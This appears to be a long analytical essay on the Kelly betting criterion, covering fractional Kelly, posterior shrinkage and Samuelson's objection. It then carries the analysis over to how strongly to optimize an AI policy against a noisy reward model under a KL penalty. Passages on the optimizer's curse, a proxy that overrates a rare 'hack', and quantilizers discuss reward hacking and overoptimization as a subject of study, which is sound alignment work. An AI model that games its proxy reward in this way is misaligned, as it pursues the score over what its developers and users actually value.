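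The estimates on the graph are unbiased, meaning that for any true probability, the estimates average out to that probability. They are not calibrated, because the true probabilities behind a given estimate don't average out to that estimate. In the second calculation, for example, whenever a bettor estimates 70%, the coin's true probability is 60%.

I think Demski is right about the logic, but this leaves Baker and McHale's result intact.

 

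*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) proposes a smaller stake to correct for using sample estimates in place of true parameters. The smaller stake does correct for that, but a bet based on a posterior mean needs no such correction. Demski was not defending full Kelly in general, and said that it "really does seem too high in some sense". SimonM granted that anyone with a full posterior distribution could simply optimize, but had written the post for people with only a vague sense of their own uncertainty. For them, a fraction of Kelly is a rough substitute for a calculation they can't do.

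Metel tested the two kinds of estimate on 10,000 simulated races and other events whose true probabilities were known. The table gives the total expected growth in the logarithm of wealth.

| Strategy | Total growth |
|---|---|
| Full Kelly on the true probabilities | 27.46 |
| Full Kelly on the posterior mean | 18.47 |
| Full Kelly on the plug-in estimate | 18.13 |
| Half Kelly on the plug-in estimate | 13.27 |

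In Metel's simulation, full Kelly on the posterior mean easily beat half Kelly. It barely beat betting on the plug-in estimate, because Metel drew the true parameters from a distribution centred on the estimated ones, which left little overestimation to correct. That design also guaranteed that the bettor's posterior was right. The simulation therefore confirms the Bayesian argument under that assumption, but it can't show how full Kelly performs when the posterior is wrong.

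### Correcting the same error twice

*Never Go Full Kelly* ends by advising bettors to adjust their probability for what the market knows and also to adjust their Kelly fraction for the remaining uncertainty. Li's warning against shrinking twice applies to this advice. SimonM shows that the formulas for these two adjustments agree if the bettor's typical edge is the same size as the market's typical error. In that case, both make the same correction, so a bettor should use only one of them.

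Lefler (2026), in *Bayesian Kelly Criterion*, gives an example of the double correction. A trader has won 7 of 12 trades at even odds, a raw win rate of 58.3%, so the Kelly stake is 16.7% of the bankroll. Lefler starts from a prior that favours win rates near 50%, which lowers the estimated win rate to 56.25% and the Kelly stake to 12.5%. This estimate already allows for the small sample. But Lefler then calculates the Kelly stake for each win rate in the posterior distribution and recommends the 25th percentile of those stakes, which is zero.

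In Lefler's own simulations, with win rates drawn from the posterior, a trader who staked 13.1%, close to full Kelly, turned 100,000 dollars into a median of about 544,000 over 200 trades. A trader who followed Lefler's recommendation still had 100,000. The larger stake does badly when Lefler instead sets the true win rate at 52%. But the posterior also gives weight to win rates well above 56%, so a result from one of the worse possibilities can't show that the stake was too large on average.

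The trader who staked 13.1% also had a median drawdown of 78%, which many people would refuse to accept. This is a good reason to bet less, but it comes from the trader's attitude to losses. Chu, Wu and Swartz (2018) derive several modified Kelly stakes for bettors who are unsure of the probabilities, and these stakes differ markedly depending on which losses the bettor wants to minimize. A bettor can reasonably shrink the estimate for noise and then reduce the stake to limit drawdowns, as long as each step has its own justification.

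### Shrinking towards the market price

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, interpret fractional Kelly as a compromise between the bettor's belief, p, and the market's, q. In a prediction market, q is the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens. They rely on the belief-mixing identity that Morse also derives, by which betting a fraction c of the Kelly stake for belief p is the same as betting the full Kelly stake for belief cp + (1 − c)q.

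The mixture has a Bayesian justification if the bettor's belief comes from t independent trials and the price reflects t′ others. Pooling all the trials gives the bettor's belief a weight of c = t/(t + t′). If the bettor has seen 60 heads in 100 tosses and the market has seen 50 heads in a different 100, together they have 110 heads in 200, or 55%. If the market's price of 50% had come from 300 tosses instead, c would be a quarter and the stake would be 5% of the bankroll. A bettor who uses half Kelly for this reason is assuming that they have as much evidence as the rest of the market combined, which is a strong assumption in a busy market.

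Market prices often deserve that much weight. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if everyone in a market bets full Kelly, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Wealth moves towards the more accurate bettors exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability towards better hypotheses, so the price predicts almost as well as the best bettor. If 100 bettors start with equal wealth, the price's total logarithmic loss is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, greater than the best bettor's, however many rounds they play. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the simple average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

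The identity is only algebra, however, and holds whether or not the price contains any information. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026), another LessWrong post, describes an eccentric who offers even odds on a game that the player wins unless two fair coins both land heads. The player's chance of winning is 75%, so full Kelly is half of their wealth. Half Kelly is a quarter of their wealth, which is what a full Kelly bettor would stake if they believed the chance was 62.5%. But the eccentric's offer is no evidence about how fair coins behave, so it gives the player no reason to revise the probability, though they might still stake less out of caution.

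Averaging can also be wrong when the price does contain information. SimonM gives the example of a murder case in which one person finds a bloody sock and thinks Bob is 40% likely to be the killer, while Alice overhears a conversation and says 20%. If the prior probability of Bob's guilt was 10%, the sock multiplied the odds by 6 and the conversation multiplied them by 2.25. If the two clues are independent, together they raise the probability to 60%, which is higher than either estimate. Someone who knows about both clues and can bet at Alice's price of 20% should therefore stake twice what Kelly gives for a belief of 40%. This works only because they know what Alice based her estimate on, and bettors rarely know what evidence a market price reflects.

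Beygelzimer and colleagues also suggest adjusting c with experience. The bettor starts by weighting their own forecasts and the market's equally, then shifts weight towards whichever have been more accurate. This has the same effect as setting aside half of the money and betting full Kelly with the rest. The bettor can never lose more than the half they bet with, and c rises as that half grows.

### What a posterior can leave out

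A posterior is only as reliable as the model behind it. Betting less is sometimes the right response to a flaw in the model, but often another response is better.

Metel doubts that any model includes all the factors that decide a horse race, and allows for this by widening the distribution of the model's parameters. This corrects the bettor's belief, and the bettor can still bet full Kelly on the corrected belief. A bettor can also assign a probability to the model being worthless and the market price being right. By the belief-mixing identity, the Kelly fraction c is then the probability that the model is sound. A 5% chance that the model is worthless lowers the stake on a 60% belief at even odds from 20% to 19% of the bankroll. To justify half Kelly this way, the bettor would have to think the model had a 50% chance of being worthless. If the bettor knows which way the model errs, correcting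 the estimate is better than cutting every stake.

A coin's bias may change while the model assumes it is constant. Suppose a coin landed heads 70 times in its first 100 tosses but only 10 times in the next 25. Pooling all the results gives 64%, so at even odds half Kelly puts 14% of wealth on heads, although the recent tosses suggest that tails is now the better bet. Giving less weight to old results can reverse the bet, but multiplying the stake by a positive fraction cannot. In simulations by Beygelzimer and colleagues, however, 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of Kelly produced a market price that behaved as if older results counted for less. Because the coin's bias never changed in those simulations, this only made the price more volatile than necessary.

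SimonM pointed out that someone who always forecasts 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still shouldn't bet. Demski replied that the problem there is that the other side knows more, which is separate from uncertainty about p. Suppose the person offering the bet on the second coin knows whether it is a 50% coin or a 70% coin. They always offer even odds on heads if it is a 50% coin, but only a quarter of the time if it is a 70% coin. The offer is then evidence that lowers the bettor's probability of heads from 60% to 54%, so the right stake is 8%, or 0.4 of the original Kelly stake. If they never offered the bet on a 70% coin, the right stake would be zero, and half Kelly would lose money.

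*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* takes a similar view of liquid prediction markets, where most people's edge against competent opponents is negative after costs. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that in theory a rational bettor facing rational opponents should set c to zero, because the price would already reflect anything the bettor knows. Betting less helps here, but the bettor still has to ask why anyone is offering the bet.

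### When the score is already a posterior mean

The Bayesian argument also applies to proxies. Suppose a reward model's score for each output is the posterior mean of its true value given everything the developers know, so that outputs scoring 8 are worth 8 on average. Then however the developers use that information to choose outputs, the average true value of the chosen outputs equals their average score. Picking the highest-scoring output therefore maximizes expected true value, and holding back because individual scores are uncertain can only lower it. Unlike a bettor, developers who care only about average true value lose nothing from volatility, so it gives them no reason to hold back.

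A raw score, by contrast, works like a plug-in estimate, and choosing the highest one favours outputs whose scores are too high (the optimizer's curse). Suppose true values average 5 with a variance of 1. An ordinary answer scores 7 with an error variance of 1, and an unusual answer scores 9 with an error variance of 4. The posterior means are 6 for the ordinary answer and 5.8 for the unusual one, so the ordinary answer is the better choice despite its lower score.

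If the error variance were the same for every answer, shrinking the scores would leave their order unchanged, and the best choice would still have the highest raw score. In betting, by contrast, even uniform noise calls for a smaller stake. Noise in the proxy justifies weaker optimization only if it is larger for some outputs than for others, or if it interacts with some other downside of moving away from the base policy. Here the base policy replaces the market price as the thing to shrink towards.

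Developers can also correct for the same uncertainty twice. If a reward model already lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs to account for uncertainty, penalizing those outputs again for the same reason would be like betting half Kelly on an estimate that the bettor has already halved. A further penalty would need another justification, such as errors that the reward model's uncertainty estimate doesn't cover.

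## Long-run growth or logarithmic utility: what the Kelly rule assumes

An AI system that optimizes a score has no bankroll, so it isn't obvious that a rule for managing one should apply to it. The Kelly rule limits the stake because volatility reduces growth. Without that effect, anyone offered a favourable bet would stake everything, even with a noisy estimate of the edge, as long as the posterior mean stayed positive.

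The Kelly rule gives up some expected wealth, and bettors usually justify this in one of two ways. The growth defence is that wealth multiplies from bet to bet, so someone who follows Kelly almost surely ends up ahead of anyone with an essentially different strategy. The utility defence is that the bettor values money logarithmically, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same. The two defences rest on different assumptions but lead to the same stake on an ordinary bet.

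### Ending ahead in the long run

Kelly justified his rule by long-run growth. In a passage quoted in the online introduction *The Kelly Criterion*, he wrote that the reason for using logarithms "has nothing to do with the value function" of the gambler. He used them because they add up over repeated bets.

Breiman (1961) proved that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is the best long-run strategy, whether measured by the bettor's fortune after a fixed number of bets or by the number of bets needed to reach a target. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, removed Breiman's assumption that returns are independent and follow the same distribution in every period. Without that assumption, the investor maximizes the expected logarithm given everything known so far.

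The long-run advantage of full Kelly betting can take a very long time to appear. On the 60% coin, a full Kelly bettor is ahead of a half Kelly bettor only if more than 57.5% of the tosses land heads. The chance of this is about 70% after 100 tosses and 94% after 1,000.

Being ahead of other bettors also doesn't guarantee a profit. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an edge of 14%. Each of the 1,000 runs started with 1,000 dollars. Full Kelly had a median final wealth of 17,269 dollars, compared with 8,043 for half Kelly, but it made a profit in only 870 runs, compared with 954 for half Kelly. Full Kelly's worst run ended with 18 dollars.

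### Samuelson's objection

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson granted that Kelly bettors would end up richer than he would "with odds that go to one", but he denied that this gave him a reason to bet as they did. Samuelson's *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted 2011) criticizes the belief that, over a long enough sequence, maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth also comes close to maximizing the expected value of any other utility function.

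Suppose a bettor values money linearly, so that a second million dollars is worth as much as the first. They start with 100 dollars and toss the 60% coin ten times. If they stake everything each time, they have a 0.6% chance of finishing with 102,400 dollars and otherwise finish with nothing. Their expected wealth is 619 dollars, compared with 148 for a Kelly bettor. They finish with less than the Kelly bettor more than 99% of the time, but staking everything is still the right choice by their own values. More tosses make ruin more likely but also increase the strategy's advantage in expected wealth.

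The objection also holds for less extreme preferences. The table gives the best stake on the 60% coin for bettors who value final wealth w differently.

| What the bettor values | Best stake | Growth rate per bet |
|---|---|---|
| w | 100% | −∞ |
| √w | 38.5% | 0.0010 |
| ln w | 20% | 0.0201 |
| −1/w | 10.1% | 0.0151 |

Each of these stakes is best for its bettor, however many bets are made. A bettor whose utility is the square root of wealth is averse to risk, yet stakes almost twice the Kelly amount and gives up nearly all long-run growth. For this bettor, the larger stake gives about 1.6 times the expected utility of the Kelly stake after 100 bets, and over 100 times after 1,000. The more cautious bettor in the last row stakes close to half the Kelly amount.

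Ziemba defends the Kelly strategy but concedes that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct. He also cites Harry Markowitz's view that if one investor's wealth eventually overtakes another's and stays ahead forever, it is fair to say that the first investor does better in the long run. Markowitz added that this doesn't mean an investor with a finite life must choose the first investor's portfolio. The growth theorem shows which strategy will probably finish ahead, but investors still have to decide how much they care about that compared with the size of the gains and losses.

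### Whether repetition is enough

The same disagreement came up on LessWrong. SimonM's post *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021) says three times at the start that Kelly is about repeated bets. Demski replied with *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021).

One of SimonM's examples is a stock that is equally likely to rise by 50% or fall by 40% each day. The average daily return is 5%, but one rise and one fall together multiply the investment by 0.9. Someone who keeps all their money in the stock will therefore almost surely lose nearly everything. If they keep 10% of their wealth in it, a rise and a fall multiply their wealth by 1.008, and if they keep the Kelly share of 25% in it, by 1.0125. SimonM concludes that people need to adjust their bets for this effect.

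The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion needs a further assumption about what people want. As Demski points out, the expected value of a product of independent returns is the product of their expected values. People who want to maximize their expected money should therefore do so at every step, however many times they bet.

A more promising argument is that the prospect of future bets changes what money is worth now. In Demski's example, someone needs $5 for a bus and has no other use for money. $2.50 is normally worthless to them, but if a stranger offers a fair double-or-nothing bet, it gives them a 50% chance of catching the bus. Demski had expected a long series of future bets to make almost any risk-averse person value present wealth roughly logarithmically, but abandoned that view after reading SimonM's post. The post cites the economist Jan Mossin's proof that some other utility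 functions keep their shape however many bets remain. The square root is one of them, which is why the stake in the table stays at 38.5%.

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to do without utility functions. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he argues that one person lives through outcomes in sequence and so should care about the average growth rate over time, instead of the average over all possible outcomes. For bets that multiply wealth, this is mathematically the same as using logarithmic utility. Demski objects that measuring growth by ratios instead of differences is just another way of introducing the logarithm. Ratios make sense for these bets because the ratio of wealth after a bet to wealth before it follows the same distribution each time. That makes long-run growth predictable, but it doesn't show that a person should value growth above everything else.

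Demski does accept one argument for Kelly that doesn't assume logarithmic utility, which is SimonM's claim that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half of the time. This matters to anyone who mainly wants to be richer than their rivals. The claim holds in the long run but not for short sequences of bets. On a single toss of the 60% coin, for example, someone who stakes 21% beats a Kelly bettor 60% of the time.

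Demski is right that repetition alone doesn't justify Kelly, but the claim that every good argument for it must assume logarithmic utility is too strong. A fund manager whose job depends on eventually outperforming every competitor has a reason to follow Kelly regardless of how they value money. SimonM agreed that Kelly maximizes logarithmic utility and said he was offering a heuristic for people who don't know their own utility function. Demski also calls Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because people seem to value money roughly logarithmically.

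### Geometric averaging without a bankroll

Garrabrant (2022) uses the term "geometric rationality" for a group of methods, including Kelly betting, that tend to maximize the geometric average of a quantity, or equivalently its expected logarithm. The quantity doesn't have to be money, and the argument for maximizing its geometric average doesn't depend on repetition.

In Garrabrant's version of the 60% coin, someone with 100 dollars imagines two possible selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, and divides the money between them according to their probabilities. The first bets 60 dollars on heads and the second bets 40 dollars on tails, for a net bet of 20 dollars on heads, which is the Kelly stake. If the bookmaker takes a cut, betting on both sides wastes money, so the two selves bargain over how to share what they would save by avoiding this. Garrabrant uses Nash bargaining,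 which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, and this again leads to the Kelly stake.

The same method can settle disagreements between real people. Garrabrant describes a couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Suppose Alice values Atlanta at 1.5 and Boston and California at 1 each, while Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 3 and California at 10. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, multiplying their values gives 1.5 for Atlanta and 3 for Boston, so they choose Boston.

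Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, in which case they will move there. Choosing Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice an expected value of 1.1 and Bob 8.2, with a product of 9.02. Choosing Boston gives them 1 and 8.6, with a product of 8.6. They now prefer Atlanta because Bob is already likely to get what he wants.

This violates the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which requires that adding the same chance of California to both options leave the preference between them unchanged. A critic would say that this makes the couple exploitable, because once the job falls through, someone could charge them to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they still take into account the fairness of the original plan. That answers the objection only if they stick to the plan after learning that California is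 impossible.

Geometric averaging can also give answers that are hard to accept when the parties share the same interests. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* discusses Joe Carlsmith's example of 1,000 people in danger. One option saves one person at random, and the other has a 1% chance of saving everyone. The geometric average of lives saved is one for the safe option and zero for the risky one, because any chance of saving nobody makes the average zero. But each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving under the safe option and a 1% chance under the risky one, so all 1,000 would choose the risky one. This case favours ordinary expected value, though Harwood still finds geometric averaging appealing as an ethical rule.

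Garrabrant's approach could justify restraint in AI when developers are unsure which of several objectives people really hold. If they treat each candidate objective as a party with a claim, maximizing the product of the values discourages them from sacrificing one objective entirely to raise another. The curvature here comes from a judgement about fairness, which developers would need to defend separately from any claim about noise in the proxy.

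### Double or nothing with the world as the stake

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a 2022 episode of the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risk to social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried specified that the two Earths must not interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. Cowen asked whether repeated play would end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

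Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected number is 1.22, but there is only a 1 in 840 chance that anything is left. Someone who values Earths linearly should accept each round, for the same reason that Samuelson's linear bettor keeps staking everything. But they have no best time to stop, because one more round always raises the expected number, and playing forever almost surely destroys everything.

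The growth defence is a good argument against playing the game forever. It is a much weaker argument against playing once, because there is no long run over which anyone could come out ahead. The Kelly stake at these odds would be 2% of the world, but the game doesn't allow partial stakes.

Logarithmic utility rules out even a single round, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It would also rule out a round with a 99.9999% chance of success, which seems too cautious for anyone who lives with small risks of catastrophe. A much weaker assumption is enough to reject Cowen's odds. If a second Earth is worth v times as much as the first, one round is favourable only if 0.51 × (1 + v) > 1, so v must be above 0.96. Someone who thinks the second Earth would be worth 5% less should therefore refuse.

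The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in 2024 described him as willing to flip a coin on the survival of life on Earth, a remark that Cowen (2024) reposted in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The judge also said that the money Bankman-Fried had risked belonged to customers. This second objection would apply to anyone who bet other people's money without permission, even at the Kelly stake.

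### When gains add instead of multiply

Suppose bets on the 60% coin are limited to one dollar per toss, and the bettor has plenty of money. Total profit is now a sum of separate wins and losses, so the law of large numbers applies to profit in dollars. Staking the full dollar every time earns 20 cents per toss on average and almost surely ends up ahead of any smaller stake. Under the growth defence, the bettor should therefore maximize expected profit here.

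In a comment on SimonM's post, John Wentworth gives the real example of high-frequency trading, where many opportunities have limited capacity, so a trader with twice as much money couldn't bet twice as much on them. Harwood notes that the case for maximizing expected value when gains are additive assumes that the bettor can keep betting while in debt. If running out of money ends the game, a bettor with a small reserve still has a reason to bet less.

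In the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and linear utility when gains added. This suggests that people's attitude to risk depends on the type of bet, but it doesn't show which attitude they should have.

The Kelly allocation can still be right when gains add and the decision-maker is neutral about risk. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (Arcos, Faist and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an idealized engine. A partition divides a box in half, and a single gas molecule has a 60% chance of being on the left. Without knowing where the molecule is, an operator moves the partition to change the left side's share of the volume. The operator gains energy if the molecule's side expands and loses energy if it shrinks. The change in energy is the logarithm of the ratio of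 that side's new share to its old share, in units set by the temperature.

Energy from separate rounds adds up rather than compounding, but an operator who cares only about the average should still move the partition no further than 60%. This yields an average of 0.0201 units per round, which equals the growth rate of a Kelly bettor on the 60% coin. Moving it to 70% loses an average of 0.0024 units per round, which matches the bettor's negative growth rate at a 40% stake. Compressing the molecule takes more and more energy the further the partition moves, so the limit holds without compounding or risk aversion.

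Arcos and colleagues also find the best position for a cautious operator. An operator with risk aversion r multiplies each side's original share by (probability/original share) raised to the power 1/(1 + r), then rescales the results to sum to one. At r = 1, this moves the partition to 55%, close to half Kelly. The formula has the same form as tilting in AI training, with the original shares as the base policy, the logarithm of the ratio as the proxy score, and β = 1/(1 + r).

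### What a proxy problem needs

A language model that answers many separate requests is more like the bettor with a one-dollar limit than one with a growing bankroll. A bad answer to one user doesn't usually reduce the value of every later answer by the same proportion. If developers care only about total quality, the growth defence gives them no reason to optimize less. The defence could apply if they trained each new model on the previous one's outputs, so that gains and losses compounded.

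Developers may instead have concave utility, so that a large fall in quality matters more to them than an equally large rise. This makes a difference when an error in the proxy affects all the answers at once, but has little effect when errors are independent across millions of answers, because those average out. Suppose that each unit of optimization strength is equally likely to raise average quality by 30% of its starting level or to lower it by 10%, and that the developers can't find out which before release. More optimization always increases expected quality, but developers who value the logarithm of quality should stop at 3.3 units, where quality either doubles or falls by a third. Their uncertainty is therefore a reason to optimize less, even when the estimate is a correct posterior mean.

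The third possibility is a direct penalty that grows with the square of the stake, as a penalty on divergence from the base policy does for small tilts. Let k be the size of the penalty, so that the value of a stake f is fμ − ½kf², where μ is the true benefit per unit. Full strength then means staking m/k on a raw estimate m. If errors are independent of the true benefits and both average zero, the expected value of staking a fraction c of full strength is the earlier expression for expected growth divided by k. The best fraction is again s²/(s² + τ²), whatever the size of k, so the shrinkage result for noisy estimates applies to any problem of this form, whether or not anything compounds. If k is zero and none of the other conditions holds, the value is linear in f, and the best choice is to optimize either as hard as possible or not at all.

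## Optimization strength as the size of a bet

The gain from tilting a model towards a proxy is proportional to the tilt. If divergence from the base policy is penalized, the penalty grows with the square of the tilt. A bettor's growth rate has the same two terms, so the best tilt can be derived in the same way as the best stake. The derivation below is original, since no earlier work appears to take the comparison with betting this far.

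### The best tilt

Let r be an output's proxy score and r̄ the average score under the base policy. For small β, tilting changes the output's probability by a relative amount of about β(r − r̄). At β = 0.01, for example, an output that scores 10 points above average becomes about 10% more likely.

Under the new probabilities, the average true value v rises by about β × Cov(r, v), where the covariance measures how much score and true value vary together under the base policy.

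The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one is about β(r − r̄) − ½β²Var(r). Under the tilted policy, r − r̄ averages βVar(r), so the KL divergence, which is the average of this logarithm, is about ½β²Var(r).

Suppose that each nat of divergence costs λ, measured in units of true value. The net gain from tilting is then

β·Cov(r, v) − ½λβ²·Var(r),

and its slope reaches zero at

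β = (1/λ) × Cov(r, v)/Var(r).

If the score equals the true value plus an unrelated error, the covariance is s² and the variance is s² + τ². The best tilt is therefore

β = (1/λ) × s²/(s² + τ²).

A developer who treated the scores as exact would choose β = 1/λ. When the scores are noisy, the best β is 1/λ multiplied by the same factor that noise applies to the Kelly stake. Doubling the best β doubles the gain but quadruples the penalty, so the net gain is zero, just as betting twice the Kelly stake produces no growth.

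The match holds term by term if each possible output counts as a bet:

| Betting | Optimizing against a proxy |
|---|---|
| A bet on offer | A possible output |
| True edge | True value relative to the base policy's average |
| Estimated edge | Proxy score relative to the average score |
| Stake | Relative change in the output's probability, β(r − r̄) |
| Betting on the other side | Making an output less likely |
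| No bet | The base policy |
| Growth lost to volatility | λ × KL divergence |
| Full Kelly on the raw estimate | β = 1/λ |

Marklund and colleagues proved the first half of this result. They consider a proxy equal to k times the true objective plus independent noise, and show that the true objective initially rises at a rate of k times its variance. They conclude that no matter how few bits about the true objective the designers can communicate, some proxy within that limit beats the starting policy if the optimization is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. They don't give a formula for the best strength, because they judge a policy by its true value alone, without penalizing divergence.

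### An example with four answers

Suppose a base policy gives four answers with equal probability. Two are worth 60 points and two are worth 40. The reward model scores one answer of each kind 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low, so the scores are 70, 50, 50 and 30. The true values and the errors both have a variance of 100, so the best fraction is one half. If the penalty is 50 points per nat of divergence, full strength is β = 0.02 and the best β is 0.01.

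The table gives exact values, without the small-tilt approximation. All gains and costs are in points.

| Fraction of full strength (c) | β | Gain in score | Gain in true value | Cost of divergence | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.015 | 2.98 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 3.95 | 1.97 | 1.96 | 0.01 |
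| 1.5 | 0.030 | 5.83 | 2.91 | 4.31 | −1.39 |

A developer who trains at full strength and looks only at the scores sees a gain of 3.95 points against a loss of 1.96. The true gain is half as large, so the loss cancels almost all of it.

In this example, true value keeps rising with β towards 60 points, because the highest-scoring answer is one of the good ones. A developer who didn't penalize divergence should therefore optimize as hard as possible, even though half the variation in the scores is noise.

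### What the result needs

The result depends on three conditions: a real price on divergence, a small tilt, and errors unrelated to true value.

The penalty matters most, because without it the net gain is linear in β for small tilts and there is no best fraction. Developers have to choose the penalty λ, whereas a bettor's loss from volatility follows from the odds and from the way wealth compounds. Developers often try several settings and keep the one that does best on a gold reward. That setting already allows for the proxy's noise, so reducing it by a further factor of c would correct for the same error twice.

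Any penalty that grows with the square of the tilt, not only KL divergence, leads to the same fraction, as it does for a stake.

At any strength, the best tilt is (1/λ) × covariance/variance, with both measured on the tilted policy's outputs. Tilting changes how often each score occurs, but not the average true value of outputs with that score. If that average is a linear function of the score, as it is when true values and errors are both normally distributed, the ratio stays constant and the small-tilt formula is exact for tilts of any size. Training at a fraction c of full strength is then the same as training at full strength on the posterior mean, which is also how shrinkage works in betting.

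The ratio can change a lot when the relationship isn't a straight line. In the earlier example with two ordinary answers and a rare hack, it starts at 1.95 because the proxy understates the difference between the ordinary answers, so someone tilting slightly should tilt further than the raw scores suggest. But the ratio falls to zero at about β = 29, where the hack has become common enough to cancel any further gain.

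Errors correlated with true value also change how hard to optimize. If the reward model overrated the 40-point answers by 15 points and underrated the 60-point answers by 15, the bad answers would score 55 and the good ones 45. The covariance between score and true value would then be negative, so even the slightest tilt toward higher scores would lower the average true value. The general formula still covers this case, but the shrinkage factor s²/(s² + τ²) doesn't.

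Developers can estimate the ratio more easily than most bettors can, because bettors rarely see their true edge, even afterwards. The ratio is the slope of a regression of true value on proxy score, so developers need a sample of outputs from the base policy with both a proxy score and a trusted rating. If errors are as large as true differences and both are normally distributed, 1,000 rated outputs would give the slope to within about 0.03 at 95% confidence.

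### The base policy as a prior

One possible reason for the KL penalty is that the base policy contains information. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the base policy as a prior and exp(score/λ) as evidence about each output, so the tilted policy is the posterior. They show that maximizing the score minus the KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from this posterior.

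On this reading, λ sets how much evidence each point of score counts for. At λ = 50, a 20-point lead multiplies an answer's relative probability by 1.49. If the scores are noisy, the lead is weaker evidence than it looks. Training at half strength reduces the multiplier to 1.22.

This gives an intuitive reason for shrinkage, but it doesn't determine λ. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on such settings. The base policy is also a doubtful prior about quality, because a language model's probabilities mainly reflect how common an output is in its training data, and a correct proof of a hard theorem may be much rarer than a plausible mistake.

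Under the Bayesian reading, uncertainty can even raise an output's score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) considers a reward model that gives each output a distribution of possible scores, with mean μ and variance σ². If exp(score/λ) is the probability that an output is optimal, averaging it over a normal distribution of scores gives an effective score of μ + σ²/(2λ). The uncertainty raises the score because the exponential gives more weight to high values than to low ones.

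They contrast this with a robust approach, in which an imagined adversary lowers the scores but is penalized for departing from the stated distribution, giving μ − σ²/(2λ). With λ = 50, an answer with a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 counts as 64 under the Bayesian approach and 56 under the robust one. A developer who wants the highest expected true value, minus the penalty on optimization, should use the mean, 60.

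Neither adjustment replaces the fraction c, which corrects for a score whose mean is wrong. If every output is equally uncertain, both adjustments shift all scores by the same amount and leave the policy unchanged, whereas c still weakens the tilt. Hahami and colleagues point out that the penalty on divergence and the allowance for an adversary serve different purposes. They set the two equal for simplicity, but developers could choose them separately.

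### Abilities lost along the way

Optimization can also damage things that the score doesn't measure. Korbak and colleagues note that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. They argue that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because people want a language model to produce more than one answer.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this problem for tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. Every policy that is always right gets the same score, whether it gives one correct answer or thousands. Adding a very small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the base policy restricted to its correct answers. If the base policy is right 20% of the time, the restricted policy is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, away from it.

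Real models may be unable to represent that policy exactly, and a small penalty can then favour a much narrower one. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five possible answers are correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original balance among the correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. By my calculation, if a correct answer is worth 1, the narrow policy scores higher once the penalty falls below about 0.064 per nat.

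Dymetman cites several studies in which training of this kind made a model's first answer more accurate but reduced its chance of finding a correct answer across many attempts, sometimes below the base model's. This is a disadvantage for anyone who relies on repeated attempts. Other researchers have dropped the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long reasoning, which may be reasonable if the checker is nearly perfect and only the first answer matters.

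The derivation fits lost abilities well if the base policy is about as good at its other tasks as any small change could make it. The damage from a small change then grows with the square of its size, so optimizing at half strength avoids three quarters of the damage. Otherwise, some small changes would improve the other tasks and others would damage them in direct proportion to their size, and half strength would avoid only half of the damage.

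### Errors that grow away from familiar outputs

A third reason to penalize KL divergence is that reward models tend to be less reliable on outputs unlike those they were trained on. If scores overstate true value by λ for every nat of divergence, then subtracting the KL penalty from the score gives a corrected estimate of true value.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes limiting optimization according to how reliable the AI system's representation of its goal is. The basic tool is a quantilizer, which ranks options by their estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as a model of human behaviour. The average error of the estimates within that top fraction can be at most 1/q times their average error across the base distribution. Gillen would take the limit on average error from data the system didn't train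 on. The system would then choose the distribution of actions that does best under the worst goal consistent with that limit.

Jessica Taylor had earlier proved a similar result for a simpler measure of reliability, the average distance between estimated and true value. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that estimates under the base distribution run evenly from 0 to 100, and that their average error is at most 5 points. The top fraction q has an average estimate of 100 − 50q, so its average true value is at least

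100 − 50q − 5/q.

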